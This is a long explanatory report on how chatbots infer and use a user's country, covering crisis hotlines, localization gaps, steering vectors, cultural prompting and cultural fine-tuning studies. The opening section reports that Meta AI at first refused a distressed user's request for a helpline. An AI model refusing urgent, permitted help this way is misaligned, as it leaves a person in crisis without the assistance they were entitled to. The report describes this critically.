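### When a chatbot knows the place but doesn't use it

Crisis lines are a severe test because a wrong number could do harm and even a short delay matters. In late 2025, Hart described in *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers* how several chatbots responded when he posed as a user in distress and asked for a helpline without saying he was in London.

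ChatGPT and Gemini listed suitable British services straight away. When he used a VPN, they gave numbers for whichever country he selected. Claude, Character.AI and DeepSeek directed him to American lines, though some also added a few international numbers or asked where he was. Meta AI refused at first, then listed services in Florida after he reworded the request. Meta blamed a technical fault, and in a later check its chatbot directed him to local help.

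Claude and Meta AI could both identify Hart's location when he asked, but they still gave him American numbers. Similarly, the models in the CAPRI test recognised a user's country but used the wrong units. Hart's test shows that giving a model access to a user's location doesn't ensure that the model will use it. The test was small and the products have changed since, so it doesn't show which chatbot is best today.

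Experts told Hart that asking for his location at the start would have been more useful than asking after giving a wrong number. One of them, the psychologist Ashleigh Golden, warned that people in acute distress may be unable to sort out an unhelpful reply and may give up. Asking has a drawback here too, so the best product would already know the user's country and use it, but if it didn't, asking one short question would be better than giving a wrong number.

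Software outside the model can also correct a wrong default. When Hart retested Ash, an app designed for mental health support, its reply still gave the American line, but a pop-up offered the right British services. Karin Andrea Stephan, cofounder and chief operating officer of another app, Earkick, said its web version was meant to give US contacts when it had no location.

Asking helps only if the model can use the reply. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* summarises research by Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues, who tested how 29 chatbots responded to a simulated crisis. According to Scienceline, 23 of them suggested emergency care, and 18 of those first gave phone numbers for a different country, usually the US. After the researchers supplied the location, only just over half of the chatbots gave the right number. For the others, asking for the user's country would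 have added a delay without improving the answer.

### The privacy cost

Most cultural defaults depend only on the country, or occasionally on a state or province, so a model doesn't need a street address to choose a date format, a currency or an emergency number. Google's *Approximate location sharing gives you more control over your location data* makes a similar distinction for websites in Chrome on Android, where a delivery order needs a precise location but local weather and news may need only an approximate one. By that standard, a product that collects precise coordinates to choose between Celsius and Fahrenheit collects far more than it needs.

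The Keyword reports that ChatGPT deletes precise location data after each reply, but that restaurant names and other local details in the reply stay in the chat history until the user removes them. A few such replies could easily show which neighbourhood someone lives in.

Asking gives users more control, since they can choose to name only a country. But their answer becomes part of the conversation, and they may not know what happens to it. Digital Watch's *OpenAI found non-compliant in Canadian ChatGPT privacy probe* describes an investigation by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and provincial regulators. The regulators found that many users wouldn't reasonably have understood that OpenAI could use their conversations for training or have human trainers review them.

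The people whose location is most often guessed wrong from their language may also have the most reason to keep it private. A migrant worker without a valid visa might want to ask about unpaid wages without telling an AI company where he lives. A model that required a location would leave him without an answer. If it briefly listed the rules for a few countries, he could find the ones that apply to him without revealing his location.

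## Telling or steering a model towards a place

Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. OpenAI's GPT-4o had learned this but didn't use it until a question named Japan: when researchers asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange", and when they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green". Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, compare this with Japanese learners of English, who often say in English that pumpkins are green but correctly answer "orange" when asked about pumpkins in America.

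### The explicit–implicit localization gap

Veselovsky and colleagues call this kind of difference the *explicit–implicit localization gap*. It is the drop in a model's local accuracy when only the language hints at the place. For Turkey, they calculate it like this:

Gap = P(local answer | English question with "I live in Turkey") − P(local answer | Turkish question alone)

The test pairs five languages with one country each: English (the United States), French (France), Russian (Russia), Turkish (Turkey) and Bengali (Bangladesh). Most questions offer a local option and an American one. For example, the model must say whether the most common alcoholic drink "around here" is rakı or whiskey, or guess whether the user lives in Istanbul or Chicago.

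The gap was usually above 10 percentage points, and smaller models had larger gaps. It averaged 35 points for Gemma 2 9B compared with 22 for Gemma 2 27B, and 37 for Llama 3.1 8B compared with 20 for Llama 3.1 70B. The largest single gap was 68 points, for the multilingual model Aya 8B in Bengali. All these models date from 2024.

A model can have a large gap without a strong American default. Asked in English with no place stated, Gemma 2 9B chose the American option only 60 per cent of the time, and adding "I live in the United States" raised this to 90 per cent. Asked in Turkish, it chose the Turkish option 56 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the model was mostly undecided when no place was stated. Without context, GPT-4o declined to answer 64 per cent of the city questions and 32 per cent of the name questions. These refusals probably widen its gap, although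 it is reasonable not to guess where a stranger lives.

A small gap isn't always good either. *YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's accuracy when questions name the country and when they don't, for countries that share a language, such as Egypt and Morocco. On multiple-choice questions about Morocco, the small model Gemma 2 2B was right 12.6 per cent of the time in both cases. Its gap was zero because it was nearly always wrong. The paper therefore also divides the gap by the average of the two accuracies, so a fall from 10 to 5 per cent counts for more than a fall from 90 to 85. The result for Morocco is still zero, but the paper also reports the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which is high only if both are.

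A single local word can have much of the effect of naming the country. Veselovsky and colleagues put a dish, currency, city or object before the question, such as "baklava", "lira", "Istanbul" or "nazar" (an amulet against the evil eye) for Turkey. This sharply reduced the gap for every model and language. Some of these words nearly give away the answer, since "Istanbul" is an option in the city questions. Even so, the gap is probably smaller in ordinary use, as with LocQA. The CAPRI results for units suggest that an open question may need a stronger cue than a choice between two options.

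### What stating the place costs

Stating the place also makes longer replies slightly more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues gave five models 24 open requests, such as inventing a holiday or writing a bedtime story, and collected 30 replies to each, with and without a stated place. They converted the replies to lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how similar the lists were. Stating the place raised the average similarity in all five models, for example from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o.

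The replies also became more stereotyped, as judged by GPT-4o. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B in English for "a recipe for a local dish", it gave ribollita, a Tuscan bread soup. When the prompt named the United States, it offered shrimp and grits as "something distinctly American, but with a little southern twist!"

However, the judge also tended to rate the replies with a stated place as more faithful to the culture. A reply with no local content can hardly be either faithful or stereotyped, so some of the stereotyping may come with any attempt to make a reply local. Several of the requests, such as explaining photosynthesis to a five-year-old, gave the model no reason to mention a country.

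### Finding where the place takes effect

To find out where in the model a stated place changes the answer, Veselovsky and colleagues used *activation patching*, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. They did this with Gemma 2 9B, which processes text in 42 layers. In simplified form, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on a source prompt that states the place, such as "I live in Russia. A common name here is (A) George, (B) Sergey." Save the activations at the last token after one layer.
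2. Start a second run on a target prompt, which asks the same question without the place and labels the options 1 and 2.
3. At the same layer of the second run, replace the activations at the last token with the saved ones.
4. Let the run finish, and repeat the procedure for every layer.

The two prompts label their options differently, so the model's answer shows what the patch carried over. If the model answers "1" (George), the patch had no effect. If it answers "B", it copied the source prompt's whole answer. If it answers "2", it took only the place from the source prompt and applied it to the target prompt's own options.

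Patches in early layers had little effect, because later layers overwrote them with information from the rest of the target prompt. Patches in late layers copied the whole answer. Patches at roughly layers 23 to 30 often made the model give the local answer with the target prompt's own label. The same layers mattered when the source prompt's language was the only clue to the place, but the effect was weaker.

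### Adding a steering vector

If a few layers carry the place, changing the activations there might localize an answer without any mention of the country. The researchers calculated a *steering vector*, a direction that they could add to the activations, as the difference between two averages:

v = average of h with the place stated − average of h without it

Here, h is the list of numbers that makes up the activations at the last token after one layer. While the model writes its reply, the researchers add the vector to each new token's activations at that layer:

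h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the activations h average (3, 5) with "I live in Turkey" and (1, 4) without it. The steering vector is the difference, (2, 1). With α = 2, steering adds (4, 2), so activations of (1, 3) become (5, 5). A negative α steers in the opposite direction, and in the tests it made answers more American.

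These are the percentages of local answers from Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Language alone | Steered | Steered with a vector from names only | Place stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the user's city | 43 | 80 | 67 | 100 |
| Guess the user's name | 61 | 74 | 75 | 91 |
| Questions on food, traditions and laws | 56 | 61 | 64 | 79 |
| CulturalBench, an existing test of customs | 75 | 77 | 77 | 86 |

Steering worked best on city questions, where it recovered about 65 per cent of the gain from stating the place. It recovered only about 20 per cent on food, traditions and laws, and 16 per cent on CulturalBench. Those last two tasks are closer to what people ask a chatbot, so the practical benefit looks modest. The researchers chose the layer and steering strength that scored best for each country, which may slightly inflate the results.

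A vector made only from questions about names worked about as well on most other tasks, so it must contain something more general than names. It might represent Turkey or just "not America", which is often sufficient to pick the right option when the only other option is American.

The same doubt applies to the universal vector, which the researchers built for each country by averaging the vectors of the other four. It raised the share of local answers from 55 to 69 per cent for Russia but only from 60 to 64 per cent for France. It generally did worse than a country's own vector. For the United States, subtracting the vector worked best, as expected if it represented "not America".

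The researchers therefore repeated the test with five options, each from a different country. Adding the universal vector still helped in every case, this time including the United States. For Turkey, it raised local answers from 29 to 44 per cent, compared with 53 per cent with Turkey's own vector and 84 per cent with the place stated. This is better evidence for a general direction that means "answer for the place this language suggests". But steering hardly worked for France, where local answers reached only 31 per cent with France's own vector, compared with 86 per cent with the place stated.

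Steering can also produce text about the wrong country. When asked for a traditional dance, the model steered towards Turkey described the dabke, which it placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. When steered towards Bangladesh, it described Bharatanatyam, which comes from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. In four of the five languages, the AI judge rated steered replies less stereotyped than replies to prompts that stated the place. It also rated them more faithful in four of the five, but most of the differences on these two measures were within the margins of error.

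All the steering results come from one small model and five languages, and nobody from the countries concerned rated the replies. The method also requires access to a model's activations. A developer could build it into a product, but someone using ChatGPT can only tell it the place.

### Later attempts at steering

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) built their vectors from more interpretable parts. They used *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature responded to olives and olive oil and was common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. The researchers found the features that best distinguished 22 countries and used them to steer three small models.

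When the prompt named no country, 33 per cent of Gemma 2 9B's replies to creative requests had activations closest to the pattern for the United States, and 27 per cent had activations closest to the pattern for the United Kingdom. AI judges compared steered replies with replies to prompts that began with "I am from" and the country's name. They judged the steered reply more faithful to the culture in 48 per cent of comparisons and less faithful in 24 per cent. They found that it mentioned rarer cultural details in 53 per cent and more common ones in 17 per cent. Combining steering with the "I am from" prompt gave better results than steering alone.

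The comparison is biased towards steering, however, because for each country the researchers looked for the lowest strength at which steering outscored stating the country in the prompt. Even so, steering alone scored lower for Egypt and Israel. Adding the country's name to the prompt fixed both cases, perhaps because the vectors for these countries didn't identify them clearly enough.

Simple averaged vectors can also make a model's longer text worse. In tests by Bounhar and colleagues, this kind of vector raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about Portuguese-speaking countries from 26 to 43 per cent but cut the score of its written answers from 5.8 to 2.6 out of 10. Vectors trained on pairs of better and worse answers did not cause this damage. Veselovsky and colleagues had seen no such drop in Gemma 2 9B, so the effect may depend on the model's size or the strength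 of the steering.

Other results are mixed. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) steered models with vectors for languages instead of countries and gained at most 1.5 percentage points on any locale, while some settings made answers worse. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) found that cultural steering worked best in deeper layers. The cultural direction there was nearly at right angles to the one for steering towards English, so in principle a developer could use both with little interference. Values may be harder to separate. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they are entangled inside models, so steering one can shift another.

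### Cultural prompting on value surveys

*Cultural prompting* means telling a model in words which country or culture to answer for. Most research on it uses survey questions about values, such as how important religion is or whether people trust their government. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, the 2023 study that found Western-leaning answers from GPT models, also tested cultural prompting. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the prompting brought the later GPT versions closer to local values for 71 to 81 per cent of countries.

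The remedy also works on open models. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) asked five of them ten survey questions and placed the answers on a two-dimensional map of national values. Adding "You are a citizen of" and the country's name cut the average distance between the model's position and that of the country's people by 29 per cent for Llama 4, 56 per cent for Llama 3.3 and amounts in between for the other three. For four of the five models, the distance fell further when software rewrote the instruction and kept the versions that scored best, even for countries it hadn't used while tuning.

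The wording of the prompt matters a good deal. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 survey questions to four recent models. The table shows how far each wording moved a model's answers towards those of a country's people, compared with asking in English without naming a country. Negative numbers mean the answers moved away.

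| Wording | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from X" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from X" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from X would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

The starting distances were 0.31 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, and even the best wording removed only about a fifth of that distance. Some of it can't be removed, because the researchers compare a model's single answer with a whole population's answers. If 62 per cent of a country says yes to a question, a model that also says yes is still 0.38 away.

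### Where cultural prompting fails

Naming a country helps most where its values differ from the model's default in well-known ways. Wedgwood and colleagues found the largest gains on religion, and in countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India. The gains were small for the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States, and even the best wording moved Qwen's answers further from those of all three countries. Trust in institutions was also hard to estimate. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated it in India and underestimated the high level in China.

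In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on a survey of work and family values. Across six countries, cultural prompting brought seven of the models closer to local answers overall but moved Llama 3.1 further away, by 27 per cent. When the prompt named France, however, the models' total distance from French values rose by 14 per cent, and all eight ended up closer to American values than to French ones.

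Even when a model's average answer moves in the right direction, its answers don't vary as much as a real population's. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that models playing someone from a given country fell short of that country's position on the map of values and gave answers much more alike than those of real people. Models' stories show a similar loss of variety.

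Personal advice shows a similar pattern. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave ten dilemmas about family, marriage and work to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Stating the country generally affected the advice more than changing the language did. With the country stated, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice more group-oriented and Gemini's more individualist, so changing the language isn't a dependable way to steer a model's advice.

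On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Japan was the exception, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes in the models. The survey measure may also partly explain the exception, because it is based on questions about topics such as divorce, religion and obedience, and Japan scores as more individualist than the United States on it.

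### Why values are not like units

Wedgwood and colleagues point out that the question of whether a 20-year-old American woman is old enough to drive has the same answer however one asks it. Most conventions work like this. A user who writes "I am from India" will normally want prices in rupees, and a model that replies in dollars has made a mistake.

A model may be right to barely change its answers about values when a user says "I am from India". The user hasn't asked it to adopt the average Indian opinion of divorce, and may disagree with that opinion or want a view from outside.

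A good survey score does not show that a model will use the right units or emergency number. Eren and colleagues call their distance measure only a proxy for cultural alignment. CAPRI is a better guide to conventions, and in its tests, stating the country or telling the model to infer it first generally helped.

### Weak language or missing knowledge

A model that does badly on questions about Nepal in Nepali may know little about Nepal, or it may just be poor at Nepali. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two by asking about 80 models two kinds of multiple-choice question, in English and in 13 other languages. Some questions required local knowledge and the others didn't. The researchers compare a model's ability in the two languages:

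GlobalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on general questions

LocalGap = the same difference, on local questions

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

They estimate ability with a standard formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

θ is the model's ability in that language and b is the question's difficulty, which they assume is the same in both languages. The average GlobalGap was −0.79. For a question that a model would get right 73 per cent of the time in English, that means about 55 per cent in the local language.

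| Languages, from fewest to most resources | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

KnowledgeGap was positive in 98 per cent of model-language pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models usually recall local knowledge more easily in the local language, but that weak command of that language hides the advantage. In the strongest models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the advantage was mostly visible without correction.

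The way the researchers assembled the questions could also explain the result. The general questions come from a test written in English and translated into the other languages, while the local ones were written in the local language and an AI model translated them into English. If translation makes questions slightly harder, or if models saw the originals during training, models would do better in English on the general questions and in the local language on the local ones. KnowledgeGap would then be positive even if models could access the knowledge equally well in both languages. Native speakers checked the English translations, which reduces any difficulty added by translation but not any advantage from having seen the originals. General questions written from scratch in each language would be a better comparison.

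The table can still help users choose which language to prompt in. When the prompt named the country, asking about local matters worked better on average in English than in Telugu or Nepali, but better in Chinese or French than in English.

The study also casts doubt on part of the explicit–implicit gap. The formula used by Veselovsky and colleagues compares an English question that states the place with a local-language question that doesn't, so the language changes along with the mention of place. LocQA's stated-locale test keeps the language the same. The 68-point gap for Aya 8B in Bengali is the most doubtful case, because Bengali isn't among the 23 languages that the 8-billion-parameter Aya models officially support. Asking the same questions in Bengali with "I live in Bangladesh" in front would show how much of the gap comes from the missing place and how much from the model's poor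 Bengali.

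## Training models to follow local conventions

Telling a model the place works only when someone remembers to do it, and steering has so far recovered only part of the same benefit. Training changes the model itself, so in principle the local answer could become its default whenever a conversation points to a particular place. A reliable model would have to meet five requirements, all of which a developer can test:

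| Requirement | What a reliable model would do |
|---|---|
| Correct without being told, if the cues suffice | Give an oven temperature in Celsius to someone who has mentioned a French phone number |
| Stable | Keep to Celsius when the user rewords the question or asks it 20 messages later |
| Extends beyond the training data | After training on Japanese and Arab customs, also improve on Peruvian customs and on units |
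| No added stereotyping | Help a Norwegian with a cover letter without mentioning fjords |
| No loss elsewhere | Keep its scores on maths, safety and other countries' facts |

A test of the first requirement also needs questions with too few cues to identify the country, such as LocQA's Spanish questions. Otherwise, a model could pass by always guessing the country from the language.

None of the training experiments below tests long conversations, though related work suggests that they should. *Model vs. User* (2026) steered three models towards particular values and tracked the effect over several turns. In one condition, the value was strong in one model's first reply (2.10 on the paper's scale) but fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second reply on. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, its strength declined from 1.13 to 0.40 over ten turns, while in an 8-billion-parameter one it held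 steady. The results of *Drift No More?* (2025) are more encouraging. Models' departures from a user's instructions levelled off instead of growing without limit, and reminders reduced them. Neither study was about units or dates, but a model that uses Celsius in its first reply could easily go back to Fahrenheit later.

### Continued pretraining on local text

In the most expensive method, a developer repeats the first stage of training by training an existing model further to predict text in one language, then instruction-tunes the result. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) compared four Japanese models made this way with the originals. Three of the tests below cover knowledge of Japan, and the fourth covers school maths in Japanese.

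| Original and Japanese version | NIILC questions | Culture part of JMMLU | JAQKET quiz | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swallow | 30.7 → 58.3 | 71.6 → 85.7 | 27.5 → 65.5 | 53.2 → 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Bakeneko | 35.4 → 32.3 | 84.3 → 83.5 | 48.4 → 51.2 | 82.4 → 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, ABEJA | 26.8 → 42.5 | 84.3 → 90.9 | 49.9 → 70.5 | 76.0 → 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, ELYZA | 26.8 → 36.2 | 84.3 → 87.3 | 49.9 → 61.7 | 76.0 → 69.2 |

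Three of the four models learned a good deal about Japan, but two of those three got worse at maths in Japanese. ABEJA's model scored 90.8 on the same problems in English, so it could presumably still do the arithmetic.

Takase and Honda also estimated how much computation each model's developers had spent on Japanese text, by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of Japanese tokens. Scores on Japanese culture rose by roughly the same number of points with each tenfold increase in this figure. Models trained from scratch followed about the same trend, so starting from a strong English model saved little computation. Sarashina 2.2, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of Japanese text from the start, scored 68.2 on the JAQKET quiz, slightly more than the larger Swallow model. The trend accounts for only 57 per cent of the variation in scores, partly because different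 companies built the models in different ways.

The study covers one language and models of up to 32 billion parameters. It also tests knowledge of Japan, not whether a model follows Japanese conventions unprompted. The Japanese-centric models described in the section on calendars had learned the era years well but still produced dates such as "Heisei 37".

### Fine-tuning on local questions and answers

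A cheaper method is to collect questions and good answers about a place and train the model to reproduce the answers. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami et al., 2026) suggests that ordinary fine-tuning data contains too little of this material. The team, from the Canadian company Cohere, used an AI model to label 5.6 million pieces of training data. The model found cultural content in 65 per cent of the sampled web text, 12 per cent of an instruction dataset and under 1 per cent of a reasoning dataset. The web sample probably exaggerates this drop because it included up to 10,000 documents for each language other than English, making it more varied than most pretraining data.

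To test whether training on cultural data would help, the team took Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, and trained it further on 474,800 examples labelled as cultural. Its score rose by 0.2 points on NormAd, a test of social norms, but fell by 0.8 on BLEnD, a test of everyday local facts, and by 5 on maths. One likely reason is that the team had machine-translated 50,000 English prompts into 66 languages, so the Swahili examples covered the same topics as the English ones instead of local topics.

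Keeping all 3.1 million examples and adding labels worked better. The labels gave details such as the topic, the type of cultural content and the country. They appeared after the prompt and again before the answer, but the team left them out of half the prompts so that the model would learn to supply them itself. This resembles the CAPRI instruction that had models work out the user's background before answering. Compared with the same training without labels, scores rose by 8 points on NormAd, which tests judgement about norms, and by 6 on BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes. Maths scores did not change, and the score on BLEnD, which tests knowledge of everyday facts, fell by a point.

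Fine-tuning can also improve a model's command of a language without adding local knowledge. The study of about 80 models by Zhang and colleagues included five that developers had each adapted to a single language. All five did better on local questions in their own language than in English. But after a correction for general command of the language, only the Greek and Polish models had a larger local advantage than ordinary models, while the Persian and Arabic ones had a slightly smaller one.

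Developers have no simple rule for choosing the examples. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure* (2026) compared fine-tuning data in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese and found that the properties associated with better cultural scores varied by language and model. Fine-tuning may also weaken safety training. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) found that training on local data generally made models better at spotting local stereotypes, but the researchers suspect that part of the gain came from undoing earlier safety training that had made the models avoid harmful material.

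### Preference tuning with local raters

Preference tuning shows the model a better and a worse reply to the same question. Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, had native speakers choose them:

1. The team gathered 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, many from existing datasets. Native speakers who had studied abroad wrote 646 of the questions, about customs that locals take for granted, using posts about culture shock for ideas.
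2. Nine models answered the questions, and native speakers rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. For each training question, the team paired the highest-rated reply with the lowest-rated one.
4. Training made the better reply more likely relative to the worse one.

The team then tested four small models on 150 new questions per culture. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 10 against a human answer, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native speakers.

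| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that models that start with more cultural knowledge benefit more. Mistral's results fit this, but Llama's don't, because Llama started almost as low as Mistral in Chinese and made the largest gain in the table.

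Local ratings also mattered less in Arabic than in Chinese. In Arabic, Llama scored 3.88 after tuning on UltraFeedback, a translated general preference dataset, and 3.87 after tuning on CARE. In Chinese, tuning on CARE gave a higher score than UltraFeedback, 4.89 to 4.16.

Preference tuning brings small gains compared with continued pretraining. On the Japanese questions, the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.63, and the Swallow version, which had continued pretraining, scored 5.69. Preference tuning then raised the Swallow version's score to 6.01. But preference tuning needs far less data, and even a quarter of CARE's Chinese pairs helped.

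The team found that the training did not harm general abilities. They did not test units, date formats or long conversations. They also treated the Arab world as one culture, so the results don't show whether a model can tell Moroccan customs from Iraqi ones.

### Reward models that check norms

Human raters can't score every reply that a model produces in training, so developers often train a second model, a *reward model*, to do it. General reward models can give high scores to replies that are polite but wrong about local customs. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a farewell party at a German workplace, where the guest of honour should open a present when they receive it. General reward models preferred a gracious reply that advised opening it later in private.

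The CRISP team collected 1,629 norms from existing datasets and had AI models turn them into everyday situations that didn't state the norm. This produced 4,192 questions from 19 cultures. Various models answered them, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers from 1 to 5 with the norm in front of it. The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of better and worse answers, using the formula

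P(answer A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r is the reward for each answer. If A's reward is one point higher than B's, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that A is better.

Next, the team used the rewards to train other models. For each situation, a model wrote a group of answers, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. A second version added a reward for showing an understanding of the relevant norm, as judged by another model:

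total reward = cultural reward + λ × probability that the answer rests on the norm

The number λ sets the weight of the second part. NormCompass is the team's own test of 222 questions, scored from 1 to 5, and CultureForest is an outside test.

| Model | Test | Before | Cultural reward | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | NormCompass | 3.27 | 3.69 | 3.86 |
| | CultureForest | 56.2 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
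| Qwen3 8B | NormCompass | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.01 |
| | CultureForest | 60.1 | 60.1 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | NormCompass | 2.29 | 3.02 | 3.09 |
| | CultureForest | 39.9 | 51.8 | 53.7 |

The NormCompass gains are the weaker evidence, because the test and the training data use the same pool of norms and GPT-5.6 Sol scored both. On CultureForest, only the weakest model improved a lot. Yuan and colleagues attribute the small drop for Qwen3 8B mainly to answers in an invalid format. Training with a general reward model instead lowered Qwen3 4B's CultureForest score from 56 to 24. The drop is so large that invalid answers may explain part of it too.

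The cultural reward improved answers where a model had missed the norm before training, but worsened them where the model had already understood it clearly. Adding the second reward reduced this harm. The reward model received the culture along with the situation, so the experiment didn't test whether models can infer a place from cues.

### NORMCRAFT

*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write down the norms that apply, then gives those norms and the user's question to a second, unchanged model, which writes the answer.

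The team started with 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned them into short scenes of up to three kinds. For the Indonesian custom of not opening a gift at once, the scenes might look like this:

| Kind of scene | Example |
|---|---|
| Before the action | A guest hands the host a wrapped present |
| Norm followed | The host thanks the guest and puts the present aside |
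| Norm broken | The host tears off the paper in front of everyone |

The correct output for all three scenes is the same norm, worded to fit each scene. Scenes that break the norm should keep the model from assuming that whatever people do in a story is the custom. Of the norms, 340 have all three scenes and the other 270 have only the norm-breaking one, for a total of 1,290 examples. For 521 of the norm-breaking scenes, the output also explains the conflict. Automatic checks and AI reviewers looked for unsupported claims and for scenes that gave the norm away.

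The team trained Qwen3.5 9B on these examples to act as the *norm generator*. The generator takes the user's question and any cultural context and produces a short list of norms. A smaller model, Qwen3.5 4B, then answers the question with this list in its prompt. In the paper's example, the reply to a request for sunscreen advice also covers suitable clothing.

GPT-5.6 Luna compared the answers with reference norms. *Coverage* is the share of answers with at least one claim that matches the reference, and *faithfulness* is the average share of an answer's claims that match. If two of an answer's four claims about norms match, it counts fully towards coverage and scores 50 per cent for faithfulness. SafeWorld and CultureBank use open questions, and SOCIAL is multiple choice.

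| Method | SafeWorld coverage | SafeWorld faithfulness | CultureBank coverage | CultureBank faithfulness | SOCIAL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering model alone | 52.4 | 31.7 | 81.3 | 17.2 | 94.0 |
| Answering model, fine-tuned | 58.8 | 39.1 | 78.7 | 34.9 | 83.5 |
| Untrained generator | 72.7 | 43.4 | 67.7 | 18.6 | 94.6 |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 | 74.9 | 23.7 | 94.8 |
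| NORMCRAFT | 76.8 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 28.1 | 97.7 |

On SafeWorld, having a larger, untrained model write out norms raised coverage by 20 points, and training that model added another four. Training mattered more for faithfulness. It also mattered more on CultureBank, where the untrained model lowered coverage.

A human evaluation makes the benefit of training less certain. Two people scored answers to 50 SafeWorld questions without knowing which system had produced them. NORMCRAFT beat the answering model alone by 22 points on coverage and 18 on faithfulness. However, the untrained generator, given three examples, scored about two points higher than NORMCRAFT on each measure. With so few questions, the true difference in coverage could be anywhere from 14 points in favour of the untrained generator to 10 in favour of NORMCRAFT.

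The same generator also raised SafeWorld coverage by 13.5 to 36.4 points in 14 other answering models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Smaller models generally gained more. On SOCIAL, it improved the scores of ten of 11 models, but the score of the largest, Qwen3.5 27B, fell from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. Strong general models could also write the norms without special training. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the generator, coverage was 84.3 per cent, above NORMCRAFT's 76.8, though faithfulness was lower at 49.4.

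The main danger is a wrong norm in the prompt, because Arif and colleagues found that models usually follow it even when they have learned the true one. NORMCRAFT doesn't give the answering model any measure of confidence in a norm, and its team didn't measure how much the extra step slows replies. An answer can also get a full coverage score for a single matching claim while missing other norms that matter.

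### Sharing knowledge without losing local answers

Developers want a model to give the same answer in every language when asked how much of the body is water, but not when asked for the emergency number. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, by Han, Agrawal and Briakou, examined whether methods that improve answers to the first kind of question worsen answers to the second.

The researchers used the base version of Gemma 3 12B and six languages: Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They define two scores:

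Transfer = accuracy on general questions after the method − accuracy before

Localization = accuracy on local questions after the method − accuracy before

The general questions come from Global MMLU, a multilingual exam. The local ones come from BLEnD, with the country's name removed so that the language is the only clue to the place. The paper calls a negative localization score *cultural erasure*.

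| Method | What it does | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual instruction tuning | Trains on 6,000 English question-and-answer pairs translated into each language | +0.9 |
| Middle-layer alignment | Also makes the internal activations for a sentence and its translation more alike | +2.3 |
| Cross-lingual optimization | Trains the model to prefer answers in the question's language over the same answers in another | +1.9 |
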